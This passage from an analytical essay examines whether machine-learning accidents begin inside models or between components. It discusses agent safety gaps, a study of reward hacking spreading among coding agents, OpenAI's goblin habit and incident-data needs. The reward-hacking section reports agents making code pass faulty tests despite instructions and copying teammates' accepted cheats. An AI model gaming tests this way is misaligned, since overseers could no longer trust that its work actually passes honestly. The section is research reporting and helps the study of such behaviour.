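The explanation was weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. Teams again took less responsibility, but this consistently explained part of the safety gap for only one of the five models. The model that read the sepsis transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The results for the safety lead are stronger evidence because the researchers decided which teams had one. Every team used Claude and faced a set of incompatible goals.

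The gaps also varied greatly between models in the same arrangement. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, about 3 points, on the news task. A control structure can show that nobody is responsible for safety, but it can't predict how much a particular model will neglect safety as a result.

### Cheating between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

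Only 7% of these agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record, where they still showed other agents a method that worked. Of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

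Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison does not prove that neighbours caused the cheating. If cheating is common in part of a network for some other reason, agents there are more likely both to cheat and to have a neighbour who does. The experiments that changed only the record's contents are better evidence of copying. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in the networks. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating where honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% where they stayed silent.

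Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, so even small changes in the task could matter.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

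| Model | Cheated when working alone | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two rows come from different experiments, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. In one team experiment, 33% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record and without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

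Under the sorting rule, the copying is an interaction because an analyst could have diagrammed the route from the faulty check to the record to the next agent. But the same diagram would also describe a team of Claude agents in which that route did no harm.

### Goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and the problem was easier to contain than to explain. The company traced it to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers containing such words.

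The Decoder reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Response for response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many as the rest of ChatGPT produced. But the remaining third of the mentions came from outside the personality. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if the developer reuses the model's answers as training data.

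OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures even more often, although it never had that personality. OpenAI therefore instructed its programming tool Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

An analyst could have drawn the loop from the model's answers back into its training data and required OpenAI to check those answers before reusing them, which would have helped contain the habit. But the diagram could not have shown why a reward meant for one personality affected the others, or why this habit spread when many other habits presumably did not. Both depend on how the network generalises from its training, as when training on insecure code makes a model malicious in other contexts.

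The goblin references were harmless and easy to notice, and a filter could remove them because OpenAI could list the words. If a model picked up a habit of giving slightly overconfident medical advice, no list of words would catch it, and the developer might need to understand the cause before it could contain the habit.

### What incident data would need to record

In most of these cases, an analyst could have described an important part of the problem without examining the model's internals. But the cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that most machine learning accidents start between components. Even if the Uber, ChatGPT and Waymo cases were a random sample and all three had clearly started between components, the true share of accidents that start there could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

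Published cases are also likely to favour interactions, which outsiders can trace more easily. Suppose that 100 accidents start between components and 100 start inside models, and that investigators manage to explain and publish 30 of the first group but only 5 of the second. Interactions would then make up

30 / (30 + 5) ≈ 86%

of the published accidents, although they caused only half of the total.

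The count also depends on who keeps the records. For 20 December, San Francisco identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, while its fire department's dispatch records show three. Waymo's cars logged 1,593 long stops. These figures measure different things, but the city also says its own count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency. It wants companies to disclose the number, length and location of such stops. Waymo has kept most of this information confidential.

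That information would help the city plan for the next power cut, but it would not show where each stop began. For that, a company would also have to keep:

- the version of the model and software in use, and the inputs they received
- what the people and programs in control knew at the time, and when they acted
- every event that meets a fixed definition, harmful or not, and how much the system was in use

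Engineers could then replay each event in a simulator in two ways, either with a different model in the same surroundings or with the same model and a change around it, such as a different number of remote staff. An event that only a different model prevents probably started inside the model, while one that only different surroundings prevent probably started between components. If either change prevents the event, as with the cheating agents, it belongs in a third category. Two teams should sort the events separately to show how much the result depends on judgement.

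The sample would not have to be large. To estimate the share of one category to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, researchers would need at most about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

randomly chosen events. California's regulator already has a definition they could use for driverless cars: a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop could be certain that the car needed the help. Reviewing all 1,593 stops would be a lot of work, but experts could review 96 of them by hand.
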